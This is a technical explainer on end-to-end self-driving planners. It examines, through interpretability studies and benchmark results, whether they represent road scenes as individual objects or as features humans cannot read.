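# Do end-to-end driving planners represent a scene as individual objects or as features humans cannot read?

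## What an end-to-end driving planner is and where the question comes from

An end-to-end driving planner is a neural network that takes in camera images and some information about the car's motion and route, and outputs a path for the car over the next few seconds. Engineers train all of its parts together to improve that path. Older self-driving software uses separate programs in sequence to find cars and pedestrians, forecast where they will go, and choose a path around them. Those programs produce a list of what they found on the road. An end-to-end planner doesn't have to produce such a list, and researchers have only begun to work out how it represents the scene instead.

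End-to-end driving is decades old. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, trace it to ALVINN, a small network by Dean Pomerleau that steered a car along public roads from camera and radar images. NVIDIA revived the idea in 2016 with PilotNet, a much larger network that learned to steer from recordings of human drivers. The term has since broadened. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that many systems now called end-to-end keep a lot of internal structure, such as maps of the ground around the car, and most output a path instead of a steering command like PilotNet's.

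Companies disagree about how far to take the approach. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building single networks that run from raw sensor data to steering, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that people cannot easily understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but Tampuu and colleagues, who have no robotaxi business, raised the same concern six years earlier.

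### From a chain of programs to one network

Stanley, the car that won a 2005 robot race sponsored by the US military, ran on about thirty software modules arranged in six layers. Later systems kept this general design. A perception module turns sensor readings into a list of objects, usually as 3D bounding boxes, each with a label ("car", "pedestrian"), a position, a size and a heading. A prediction module adds a likely path for each object. The planning module uses this list to plan the car's motion, and a control module converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

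The investigation of one fatal crash shows how readable such lists can be. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's data to draw up a timeline of how the software labelled her and what path it predicted for her. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. The label then alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and at 2.6 seconds it became "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as standing still or, if a label lasted, as travelling along the neighbouring lane. The forecast did not put her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The fault is visible in the timeline, and Uber later changed the software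 to keep an object's history when its label changes.

The lists also lose information, because once perception has reduced a car to a box, later modules cannot recover what the box left out. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A person can guess from the reflection that a car is there, and in principle so can a network that works from the image, but a planner that receives only boxes cannot. They also mention a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street a child may be running after it, so slowing down makes sense, while on a motorway hard braking may be the bigger danger. A pipeline's designers have to decide beforehand to include balls in the list and specify what a ball means in each setting.

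In end-to-end training, the network learns from data what to pass from one stage to the next, without being told. In the most common form, imitation learning, the network proposes a path for a recorded scene, and a training program measures how far that path lies from the one a human driver took. The program then works backwards through the network, adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network drives somewhat like the people in the recordings.

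A planner trained this way can still include object lists. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system whose parts exchange learned vectors and pass training corrections through the whole system, but which also outputs explicit objects and road elements so that other software can check its plans. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Because "end-to-end" refers to how engineers trained a planner, a reader can't infer from the label what is inside it.

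### One camera frame, step by step

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS), a planner that uses a single front camera and is small enough to make its inner workings easier to follow. Like any neural network, SMTS consists of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every frame, so anything the planner registers about the current scene must be in its activations.

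The camera image first goes through a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. In SMTS, each token is 384 numbers long. The number of tokens varies between planners. Alpamayo 1, a much larger model from NVIDIA, ends up with 180 per camera image. The patch edges don't follow the outlines of objects. A nearby bus may spread over dozens of patches, while a single patch covering a distant part of the scene may contain half a pedestrian, some kerb and part of a shop sign.

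Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. The layer computes three vectors: a query from the token it is updating, and a key and a value from every token it can draw on. It compares the query q with each key k by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products, and then turns the results into weights that sum to one:

weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

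Here d is the length of the vectors. The layer adds up the values in these proportions and uses the sum to update the token. If the query for a patch of road matches the key for a patch of brake light, some of what the network has computed about the brake light ends up in the token for the road. Transformers repeat this many times. By the late layers, a token may carry information from all over the image, so its original position no longer reliably indicates what it holds.

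Some planners add a step here that rearranges everything into a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground around the car seen from above. Each cell covers a small area of ground and combines information from whichever cameras can see it. This puts lanes, distances and free space into the same coordinates as the path, which Guan and colleagues consider the grid's main advantage for planning. A person can tell which area a cell covers, but not necessarily what its vector represents about that area, because the contents are learned in training. Other designs reserve a vector for each road user.

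SMTS condenses the scene into a single vector instead of a grid. The vector starts as a query made only from the ego state (here the car's own recent motion) and a route command such as "go left". Four transformer blocks then update it by attention over the image tokens. The resulting 384 numbers are the only information about the scene that the rest of the planner receives.

A small network decodes this final vector into a set of candidate paths. It predicts a speed and a rate of turn for each time step, and a simple model of how a car moves converts these into waypoints, the positions the car should reach. In the next step, trajectory scoring, another small network rates each candidate, and the planner picks the one with the best score. Other planners produce a single path directly. Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model, which means a model trained on images and text and then extended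 to output actions. It passes its result to a separate 36-layer network, the trajectory expert, which refines random noise into a path.

SMTS goes from pixels to a path without outputting labels for pedestrians or traffic lights in between. During training, an extra output estimated the distance to each part of the image, which helped the network retain geometric information, but the network was not given a list of objects to reproduce.

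### How researchers test planners

The simplest test is to compare a plan with a recording. In open-loop testing the planner receives the images and ego state from a real drive and proposes a path, which then has no effect on anything. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned position p and the recorded position g over T time steps:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ − gₜ‖

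A path that stays one metre to the side of the human driver's has an ADE of one metre. For planners that offer several candidate paths, researchers often report minADE, the lowest ADE among the candidates.

Open-loop studies often use two collections of driving recordings, nuScenes and Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving. nuScenes contains scenes about 20 seconds long from Boston and Singapore, with six cameras around the car. It was made for perception research, and planning researchers adopted it later. Waymo's dataset is newer and deliberately harder. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched Waymo's logs for situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of ordinary driving, such as construction zones or furniture on the road. They released 4,021 segments with eight camera views, the car's past motion and a command to go straight, left or right. On Waymo's validation scenes,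 Gagvani and colleagues measured an ADE of 1.40 metres for SMTS and between 1.48 and 1.50 metres for three other planners.

ADE's weakness is that it gives a planner a worse score for braking a little earlier than the recorded driver, even though there is usually more than one good way to drive. Xu and colleagues therefore had experts rate three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10, and score a planner by how well its path agrees with those ratings.

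*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera images. It performed about as well on nuScenes as planners that used cameras, and cut the average distance error by about 20 per cent. This works because a car usually continues moving as it was. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that when camera-based planners also receive the ego state, it largely determines their paths. Because of this shortcut, Gagvani and colleagues let the ego state into SMTS only through the starting query. The shortcut makes it harder to study how a planner represents pedestrians, because a planner can score well while making little use of the image they appear in.

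In closed-loop testing, the plan moves the car, so if the car drifts towards the kerb, the next image shows the kerb closer. Small errors can add up until the car is in a position that no human driver in the training data was ever in. Testing this way in real traffic is dangerous, so researchers use simulators, most often CARLA, which draws new camera images as the simulated car moves. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that the standard set of CARLA tests is Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes that each stage one difficult situation. Simulators are less realistic than real roads because the images are computer graphics and a program controls the other cars.

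NAVSIM is a compromise between the two. It starts from real recordings, takes a four-second plan from the planner and has a simulated car carry it out, while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the simulated car does. The planner gets no chance to revise its plan along the way. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the score of the original version as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

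where NC stands for avoiding collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time gap before any possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a zero on either brings the whole score to zero, however smooth the ride.

### Where the question comes from

All of these tests evaluate the path. In *What Do They See?* (July 2026), Panda, Maia and colleagues tried to find out which things in the scene the path depends on. They took 210 front-camera images from nuScenes, used an image generator to replace one object at a time with plausible background, and ran Alpamayo 1 on every altered copy to measure how far its plan moved. Some of the objects whose removal moved the plan a lot were ones a human driver would have ignored. This led them to ask whether the model treats a scene as a sum of individual objects,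 each with its own influence on the outcome, or encodes "an entirely different set of internal features" that match nothing a person would pick out on the road.

Finding out whether a planner represents objects individually requires looking at its activations, not just erasing objects and seeing how the plan changes. Suppose the plan speeds up once a pedestrian is erased from the crossing. The planner may have had an internal unit for that pedestrian, or it may have had a single quantity for how strongly the whole scene calls for stopping, to which the pedestrian, a red light and the brake lights ahead all contributed. Erasing the pedestrian could change the path in the same way in both cases.

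The wording of Panda and colleagues also combines the question of whether the internal units correspond to objects with the question of whether people can read them. A planner could keep one vector for every car on the road in a form that nobody can decipher, or it could have a readable feature, such as "about to turn left", that doesn't belong to any object.

The difference matters in crash investigations. If a planner keeps a separate, readable representation of each road user, an investigator with its stored activations might be able to rebuild a timeline like the one the NTSB had for the Tempe crash. Otherwise, there may be no separate record of the pedestrian to examine, and the investigator will need another way to explain why the car failed to stop.

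## What it would mean for a planner to represent a scene as objects

Panda and colleagues combined the question of whether a planner's internal units correspond to objects with the question of whether people can read those units. A driving planner can have any of the four combinations of answers. A feature counts as readable if someone can state what it means and use that statement to predict when it will be active.

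If a planner keeps one vector for each nearby car, and some of the numbers in that vector give the car's position, then that part of the vector is both object-like and readable. Diffusion Planner, one of the systems in *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), comes close to this because it works from separate tokens for road users, static objects and lanes. But it gets these tokens from a ready-made description of the scene, so it didn't have to learn to find objects in an image.

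The rest of the car's vector may be specific to that car but unreadable to humans. If the vector has 256 numbers and researchers can explain ten of them, the other 246 might encode whatever mixture of the car's shape, its recent motion and the road surface behind it happened to help with planning during training.

Many readable features don't describe individual objects. One example is the length of free road ahead, which describes where objects are absent. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied GTRS, a planner that scores a large set of candidate paths. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and found a feature that responds to yellow road markings at left turns. They read it as a sign that a left turn is possible. In the scene they examined, it was strongly active but counted against the chosen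 path, which went straight. In SMTS, the small single-camera planner, Gagvani and colleagues found a group of features that are most active when the car is stopped or moving slowly straight ahead.

GTRS also has a feature, number 177, that lowers several of the planner's scores, but Motzkus and Bernhard assign it no meaning. For now it is neither object-like nor readable, though that could change if someone finds that it responds to, say, parked lorries.

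### Five criteria for object-like representation

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) sets out what a network needs to handle objects as separate things. The network has to keep information about different objects apart, describe them in a common format so that it can compare them, and make the features of each object act as a unit. For a planner, it also matters whether the objects affect the planned path. This gives five properties that researchers can measure.

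At the most basic level, representing a scene as objects means that an object's properties can be decoded from the planner's activations. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the activations. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving model, trained by imitation, in which probes recover information about surrounding vehicles better from an early layer than from a late one. iPad, a planner that refines a set of candidate paths, fails this test for anything that only its rear camera can see. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed that camera's images, the features they were tracking did not change, so no probe could use those features to detect a van approaching from behind.

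Being able to decode objects from a planner's activations is a weak criterion, because a good detector can also find the cars in the raw image. A stricter criterion is that researchers can separate the part of the activation that holds each object's information from the rest. Diffusion Planner's tokens meet this criterion, at least until its transformer mixes them. A bird's-eye-view grid meets it only partly. Greff and colleagues call the grid's cells spatial slots and point out that an object changes slots when it moves, which makes it harder to keep track of which object is which.

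Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, worked out conditions under which a network is guaranteed to separate objects without labels. They imagine an image as the output of a function f that draws a scene from several slots, each holding the properties of one object. The condition concerns the Jacobian of f, a table with a row for every pixel and a column for every number in the slots. Each entry gives how much that pixel changes when that number changes slightly. For any pixel n and any two different slots z_j and z_k, at least one of these must be zero:

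∂fₙ/∂z_j or ∂fₙ/∂z_k

Each pixel depends on at most one slot, so adjusting the slot for the red car changes the red car's pixels but not the cyclist's.

This doesn't stop one slot from drawing two cars, so Brady and colleagues add a second condition, irreducibility. However one divides an object's pixels into two groups, the groups must share some of the information needed to draw them. The front and back of a car share its position and colour, for instance, while two unrelated cars need separate information. If real scenes satisfy both conditions, a network must represent one object per slot, provided that it can reconstruct every image exactly, its slots have no spare room, and each pixel depends on at most one slot.

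The theorem doesn't guarantee that people can read what a slot contains. It allows any reversible scrambling of the numbers inside a slot, so a slot can represent one car perfectly without any individual number meaning anything to a person. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to planners, because they learn to output paths and don't need to keep enough information to redraw the image. Reflections and the edges of partly hidden objects, both common on a wet street at night, also break the one-slot-per-pixel rule.

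A network built around slots can still fail the separability criterion. Brady and colleagues trained three existing types of slot model on images of two to four simple shapes. Each shape had five properties, but each slot had room for 16 numbers, and the models stored information about other shapes in some of the spare room.

### Binding

Another criterion is binding, which means keeping track of which properties belong to the same object. Greff and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has units for "red", "green", "apple" and "pear". A red apple and a green pear activate all four, but so do a green apple and a red pear. Similarly, a planner with only units for "van", "cyclist", "turning" and "waiting" couldn't tell which of the two was about to turn. It would pass a simple decoding test for each property but lack information it needs to drive safely.

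Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested binding in general-purpose vision models in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* They trained a probe to tell whether two image patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The probe reached 90.2 per cent with the large version of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, but only 76.3 per cent with MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The two models have similar architectures, so binding seems to depend on what a network learns to do.

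Despite its high score, DINOv2 has weaknesses that matter on the road. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the link between two patches of one object weakens as the distance between them grows. The probe correctly joined 97.5 per cent of patch pairs for the smallest objects but only 61.6 per cent for the largest. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. A bus close to the camera and a row of parked cars are therefore both difficult.

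Neither study tested a planner, but planners use these vision models to process their images. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026), for example, compares DINOv2 with other image encoders inside the same planner. A planner that starts with well-bound patches may still lose the information about which properties belong together when it compresses the scene.

### Whether the objects matter to the plan

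A planner could hold a separate, well-bound representation of every pedestrian and ignore all of them, so these representations also have to affect the path it plans. To test this, researchers change the internal features and see how the output changes. Motzkus and Bernhard did so with GTRS features that are active when there is a car ahead, replacing each with its average value. This changed the collision scores of paths likely to hit the car much more than those of safe paths, as one would expect if the planner used these features to avoid the car.

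SMTS gives a weaker result. Gagvani and colleagues added pedestrians and stop signs to images, or turned green lights red, and noted which features responded, then manually increased those features' values. Braking changed in the expected direction 61 per cent of the time, and the correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.17. Some features that respond to a new pedestrian evidently do little to make the car brake.

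The last criterion is that the plan depends mostly on objects. The planning module in an older pipeline meets this almost by design, because its inputs are little more than a list of objects, a map and the car's own motion. SMTS probably doesn't meet it. Gagvani and colleagues ran SMTS on 9,000 images, combining each with six pairings of route command and past motion, and measured how much each input contributed to the variation in its final features. The image accounted for 14.3 per cent on its own and another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. SMTS can only detect other road users through the image, so objects account for at most a third of the variation, and some of that third must come from the road itself. This figure is a rough guide, because it depends on the commands and motions tested, and a feature can vary a lot without affecting the path much.

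Some evidence also suggests that planners need more from an image than its objects. In *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, a planner using an encoder that had learned to group pixels into objects scored 88.9 on an extended version of NAVSIM. The same planner scored 90.5 with an encoder trained to estimate depth. The paper suggests that depth training may have given the planner information about the scene's geometry that grouping alone did not.

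### Why the path alone cannot settle the question

It is tempting to skip the activations and look for objects in the planner's behaviour. If a planner treats a scene as a sum of objects, the argument goes, then each object should make its own contribution to the path, and the contributions should add up. Let f be the distance the planner intends to travel over the next few seconds, and let A and B be two objects. The interaction term is

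I = f(A,B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none)

where f(A,B) is the distance with both objects present, f(A) and f(B) are the distances with only one of them, and f(none) is the distance with neither. Rearranged, I is the effect of adding A when B is present minus the effect of adding A when B is absent. If I is zero, the effects of the two objects are additive.

Now suppose the car is approaching a crossing where a red light and a pedestrian are each enough to make it stop.

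| Scene | Planned distance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 m |
| Red light only | 0 m |
| Pedestrian only | 0 m |
| Both | 0 m |

When the scene contains both a pedestrian and a red light, removing only one of them doesn't change the plan, because the other is still there. Removing both changes the plan by 10 metres. The interaction term is 0 − 0 − 0 + 10 = 10, so the effects are far from additive.

A planner with a perfect list of objects would also produce non-additive output. It could have one slot for the light and one for the pedestrian, work out how far each allows the car to go, and take the smaller distance. Driving correctly requires this, so non-additive output does not show that the planner fails to represent objects. Panda and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a pedestrian on a crossing and two red lights are all reasons to stop. If each is enough to make the planner stop,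 removing any one or two of them leaves the plan unchanged.

A planner can also behave additively without representing individual objects. For example, a planner might shorten its path by a centimetre for every image patch that contains a lit brake light. Two braking cars in different parts of the image would then shorten the path by the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction term would be zero even though nothing in the planner would correspond to a car.

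Additivity does help identify objects when it describes how a scene produces an image. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain conditions, a network that builds images by adding a separate image for each object will separate the objects correctly. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) extended this to objects that affect one another's appearance. It measures interaction with the derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b, which is zero when changing a has no effect on how strongly the output depends on b. Adding up this derivative while gradually fading two objects into a scene gives I.

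One principle of how scenes are put together is that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. Moving only the front half of a car destroys the car, whereas moving the whole car leaves the street intact. But traffic rules and the need to avoid collisions make separate objects interact strongly in their effect on a planner's path, even when they hardly interact in the image.

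### What "cannot be read" could mean

A feature may be unreadable only because nobody has named it yet. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such features in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from. They then showed four leading grandmasters example positions. In one, most players would capture on the kingside with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying these examples, the grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

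Four players are a small sample, but the result shows that people can learn to recognise a pattern before they have a word for it. A planner might likewise have a feature for an arrangement of traffic that experienced drivers would recognise from examples.

Other features may be impossible to name because people can't perceive what they respond to. Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can make a network misclassify it. To explain this, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that are very useful for predicting the right label but that small changes easily disrupt. As evidence, they showed that networks could learn to classify ordinary images from datasets in which only these patterns were informative. If planners rely on similar patterns, a researcher could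 find such a feature and measure its effect on the path but have no way to describe it in terms of the road.

Researchers dispute how far this explanation goes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some misleading images exploit blind spots in one particular network rather than such patterns.

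There may also be too many features to name. Motzkus and Bernhard found several GTRS features that respond to a car ahead but differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Their preferred autoencoder has 256 features and uses up to 64 of them for each candidate path, so a complete account of one path could involve 64 features even if all of them had names. Motzkus and Bernhard consider it "generally not feasible" to name every feature, partly because some may not correspond to a clear concept.

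A method can miss objects that a model does represent. Panda and colleagues applied the logit lens, which translates a language model's activations into words, to Alpamayo 1. Removing an object barely changed the probability of its label, and removing a bus even made "bus" slightly more likely. They concluded that the model does not represent objects as word-like categories, but it may represent them in some other form. Li and colleagues found that a probe that multiplied the activations of two patches detected binding much better than one that only added them, so a researcher using the simpler probe could have missed much of it.

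## Planners built with a slot for each object

Some planners are designed to reserve a separate vector, called an object slot, for each road user or other object. Papers on driving usually call this vector an object query or agent query.

### A list of boxes as input

The simplest way to fill the slots is to give the planner a list of boxes. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) does this in the CARLA simulator, which can provide the exact position of every vehicle. PlanT receives six numbers for each nearby vehicle: two for position, two for size, and one each for heading and speed. Boxes in the same format mark the route ahead. The network multiplies each set of six numbers by a learned matrix to get a longer vector, then adds another learned vector that marks it as a vehicle or a piece of route. The resulting vectors are the tokens of an ordinary transformer. One extra token collects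 information from all the others by attention, and a small network turns it into four waypoints.

During training, PlanT also has to predict each vehicle's next position, speed, heading and size from that vehicle's token. This encourages every token to keep information about its own vehicle.

Renz and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues had already extracted objects from images in 2019, but then drew them onto a map seen from above and gave the planner the map. To compare the two formats, Renz and colleagues built PlanCNN, which receives the same boxes as PlanT, but drawn as a picture. On a set of long CARLA routes, PlanT had a driving score of 81.4 out of 100 and PlanCNN 77.5. The score combines how much of the route a planner completes with penalties for collisions and other infractions. PlanT's score varied by 6.5 points between runs, so this is weak evidence that separate boxes lead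 to better driving. The gain in speed is clearer, because the smallest version of PlanT matched PlanCNN's score and ran 5.3 times as fast.

### Slots filled from camera images

UniAD, the planner from *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), and VAD (Jiang and colleagues, 2023) have to find the objects themselves. Both first combine the camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid. Each planner has a fixed set of slots that start with the same learned values in every scene and then collect information from the grid by attention.

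A detection head, a small network attached to the slots, turns each slot into a class, such as "car", and a 3D box. During training, a program pairs each box that people have drawn around a real object with the box from one slot. It then adjusts the network so that the slot's box matches the human-drawn box more closely. Slots without a partner learn to give a low score for every class. Since two slots can't both be paired with the same car, they learn to pick out different ones.

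There are usually more slots than road users, so many slots are empty. *Hint-AD* (2024), which describes in words what a planner is doing, uses only VAD slots with a class score above 0.5.

UniAD passes the slots of tracked objects to a motion head, which predicts where each will go, together with a slot for the car itself. It then predicts which areas of the road will be occupied, and plans a path. VAD's planner is easier to write down. *VLAD* (2025), which adds a language model to VAD, gives its steps, which in simplified form are

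e′ = attend(e, road-user slots)

e″ = attend(e′, map slots)

path = plan(e′, e″, s, c)

where e is a learned vector for the car itself, s is the ego state and c is the route command. In the first step, each road user contributes a separate term to the attention sum. But the weights have to add up to one, so an extra parked van reduces the weight on everyone else, and the effects of two objects on the path need not add up.

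More recent planners have dropped the grid because most of its cells cover empty space. In *DriveTransformer* (Jia and colleagues, 2025), slots for road users, map elements and the plan collect information directly from the camera features. The slots also exchange information in every block, and the network stores them for later frames. This design saves computation, but a car's slot can hold information about its neighbours. The planning slot can also draw on the camera features without going through the road-user slots.

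*SparseDrive* (2024), another planner without a grid, has a similar bypass. According to *Divide and Merge* (2025), SparseDrive creates the vector for the car itself from the front camera image and an estimate of the car's previous motion. A pedestrian in that image could therefore affect the plan without having a slot.

### Slots learned without labels

UniAD and VAD need hand-drawn boxes around objects for training. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention, which can group an image into objects without such boxes by making the slots compete for each location in the image.

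The network first draws random starting values for all the slots from one learned distribution. It then computes a key k and a value v for each image location n, and a query q for each slot s. The share of location n that goes to slot s is

a(n,s) = exp(kₙ·qₛ/√D) / Σⱼ exp(kₙ·qⱼ/√D)

where D is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the slots j. In ordinary attention, the sum runs over the locations instead, so two slots can both put all their weight on the same location. Here they have to share it. Suppose three slots match a patch of red paint with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their shares are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the first slot's score rises to 3, it gets 84 per cent, and the second slot's share falls to 11 per cent even though its own score hasn't changed.

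Each slot then averages the values v, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot. The updated slots produce new queries, and the process repeats. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points.

The network learns without labels by reconstructing the original image and comparing the two. A decoder draws a partial image and a mask from each slot, then combines them into the reconstruction. On one set of images of simple 3D shapes, which are much easier than street scenes, the resulting groups of pixels scored 98.8 out of 100 for agreement with the true objects.

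*CarFormer* (Hamdan and Güney, 2024) uses a video version of slot attention for driving in CARLA. Each frame's slots start from the previous frame's, which helps a slot stay with the same car. A transformer then takes 30 slots of 128 numbers each, along with the route, speed and traffic light, and plans a path.

CarFormer extracts its slots from the simulator's exact maps rather than from camera images. Hamdan and Güney gave each vehicle on these maps a random colour from a set of 14 to make the vehicles easier to separate. The network gets no labels matching slots to cars, but the colours reveal much of the grouping.

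Increasing the number of slots from seven to 30 raised CarFormer's driving score from 48.2 to 71.5. Many of the infractions with fewer slots involved motorbikes and bicycles. These cover so few pixels that leaving them out hardly increases the reconstruction error, so a model trained to reduce that error can miss cyclists, who are among the most vulnerable people on the road. When Hamdan and Güney enlarged every small vehicle to at least 4.9 by 2.12 metres, the score with 30 slots rose to 74.9, higher than PlanT's in the same tests.

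Researchers are still working out how many slots to use. *MetaSlot* (2025) is designed to remove the fixed number, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) merges slots during training.

### What a slot contains

A VAD slot has 256 numbers. People can check what its heads decode from it, namely a class, a box and a forecast of the object's motion, against the real road. To see how much this leaves unread, suppose a detection head simply multiplies the slot z by a table of weights W to get ten numbers:

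y = Wz

W has ten rows and 256 columns, so there are at least 246 independent directions δ for which Wδ = 0. Moving z along any of them changes the slot but leaves the decoded box unchanged. Adding a motion head with a few dozen outputs would reduce the number of these directions but not eliminate them. Real heads have several layers, so this count doesn't apply exactly, but a few dozen outputs still can't uniquely determine 256 inputs.

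VAD's planner uses the whole slot, not just the decoded box. It computes keys and values from all 256 numbers using its own weights, so two slots that decode to identical white vans can lead to different paths. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) points out that VAD mixes the ego state into its grid before the slots take information from it. A van's slot could therefore also contain information about how fast the planner's own car is moving.

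CarFormer's slots must also contain some information about motion, because the transformer could use them to predict where vehicles would be in the next frame, even though nobody gave the slots a speed or heading for each vehicle. Its predictions overlapped with the true positions by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for assuming that nothing moves. The forecasts don't show which of the 128 numbers hold the motion information.

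The decoded list of boxes can also be incomplete. Hu and colleagues show a scene in which UniAD's detector misses an object, but the planner's attention still falls on the area where it is. Someone who read only the list would conclude that UniAD had no information about the object. When a planner reserves one vector for each object, people know where to look for information about that object, but they still can't read the vector.

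### Whether the plan depends on the slots

To estimate which vehicles matter most to PlanT, Renz and colleagues added up its collecting token's attention to each one. They then let CARLA's rule-based expert driver react only to the top-ranked vehicle. The expert still reached 96.8 per cent of its usual score, compared with 29.1 per cent when it could react only to the nearest vehicle. PlanT's attention evidently picks out vehicles that are important for safe driving. But the test measured the expert's driving, and PlanT's own path might also depend on other vehicles.

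Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, asked whether a planner needs object slots as input. Their planner receives only the bird's-eye-view grid. Other modules use the same grid to track objects and predict their motion, to draw a map, and to predict which areas will be occupied. All the modules train together, but engineers can later switch off every module except the planner to save time. This can't change the planned path, because the planner takes no input from the other modules.

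On nuScenes, PARA-Drive reduced distance errors by up to 28.8 per cent and collision rates by up to 43.3 per cent compared with earlier planners. Weng and colleagues got the best plans only when they trained the grid on object motion, occupancy and mapping together. Learning about objects improved the grid, even though the planner never used the object slots. UniAD learned to plan with its slots, so this doesn't mean it could do without them.

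All of these tests were open-loop, a weakness that *DriveTransformer* criticises. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) takes up the idea for closed-loop driving and argues that engineers can remove some modules without making the driving worse, as long as they keep the grid. *UniTeD* (2026) adds evidence that learning about objects is useful. Its NAVSIM score was 2.8 points higher when it combined perception and planning in one framework than when it kept them separate.

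Weng and colleagues also compared UniAD and VAD with their own version of the camera-free network that had done well on nuScenes. Over the whole validation set, the camera-free network collided less often than either. But in 686 frames when the car was turning or changing lanes, its collision rate was 0.94 per cent, compared with 0.34 for VAD and 0.15 for UniAD. The cameras seem to help UniAD and VAD in these situations, though the comparison doesn't show whether camera information reaches the plan through the slots.

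Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, tested the link between detection and planning more directly. They used recordings from nuScenes to build a simulator with realistic camera images, and inserted vehicles that the car would hit in about four seconds if it carried on as before. The inserted vehicle stood in the car's lane, approached head-on or crossed from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small variations.

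They also wrote a simple rule that used the planners' own detections. The car braked if UniAD or VAD detected an object within two seconds' travel in a four-metre-wide corridor ahead. Otherwise, it kept its speed. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Driver | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| VAD, network only | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
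| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

The planners had usually detected the stationary vehicle they drove into. When it was 5 to 15 metres away, UniAD detected it 97 per cent of the time and VAD every time. Any overlap with the true box counted as a detection, which is a lenient standard, but the detections were good enough for the braking rule to avoid most of the crashes. The rule did worse in the other scenarios, partly because braking can't prevent a head-on collision with a car that keeps coming.

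UniAD includes a separate correction step that pushes the planned path away from areas UniAD predicts will be occupied. This step lowered UniAD's collision rate for stationary vehicles to 34.8 per cent, and a similar step lowered VAD's to 28.7 per cent. Both steps used information that the networks already had but had not used well enough in their plans. VAD was even trained with penalties for plans that conflicted with its own detections, but this training did not carry over to the emergencies.

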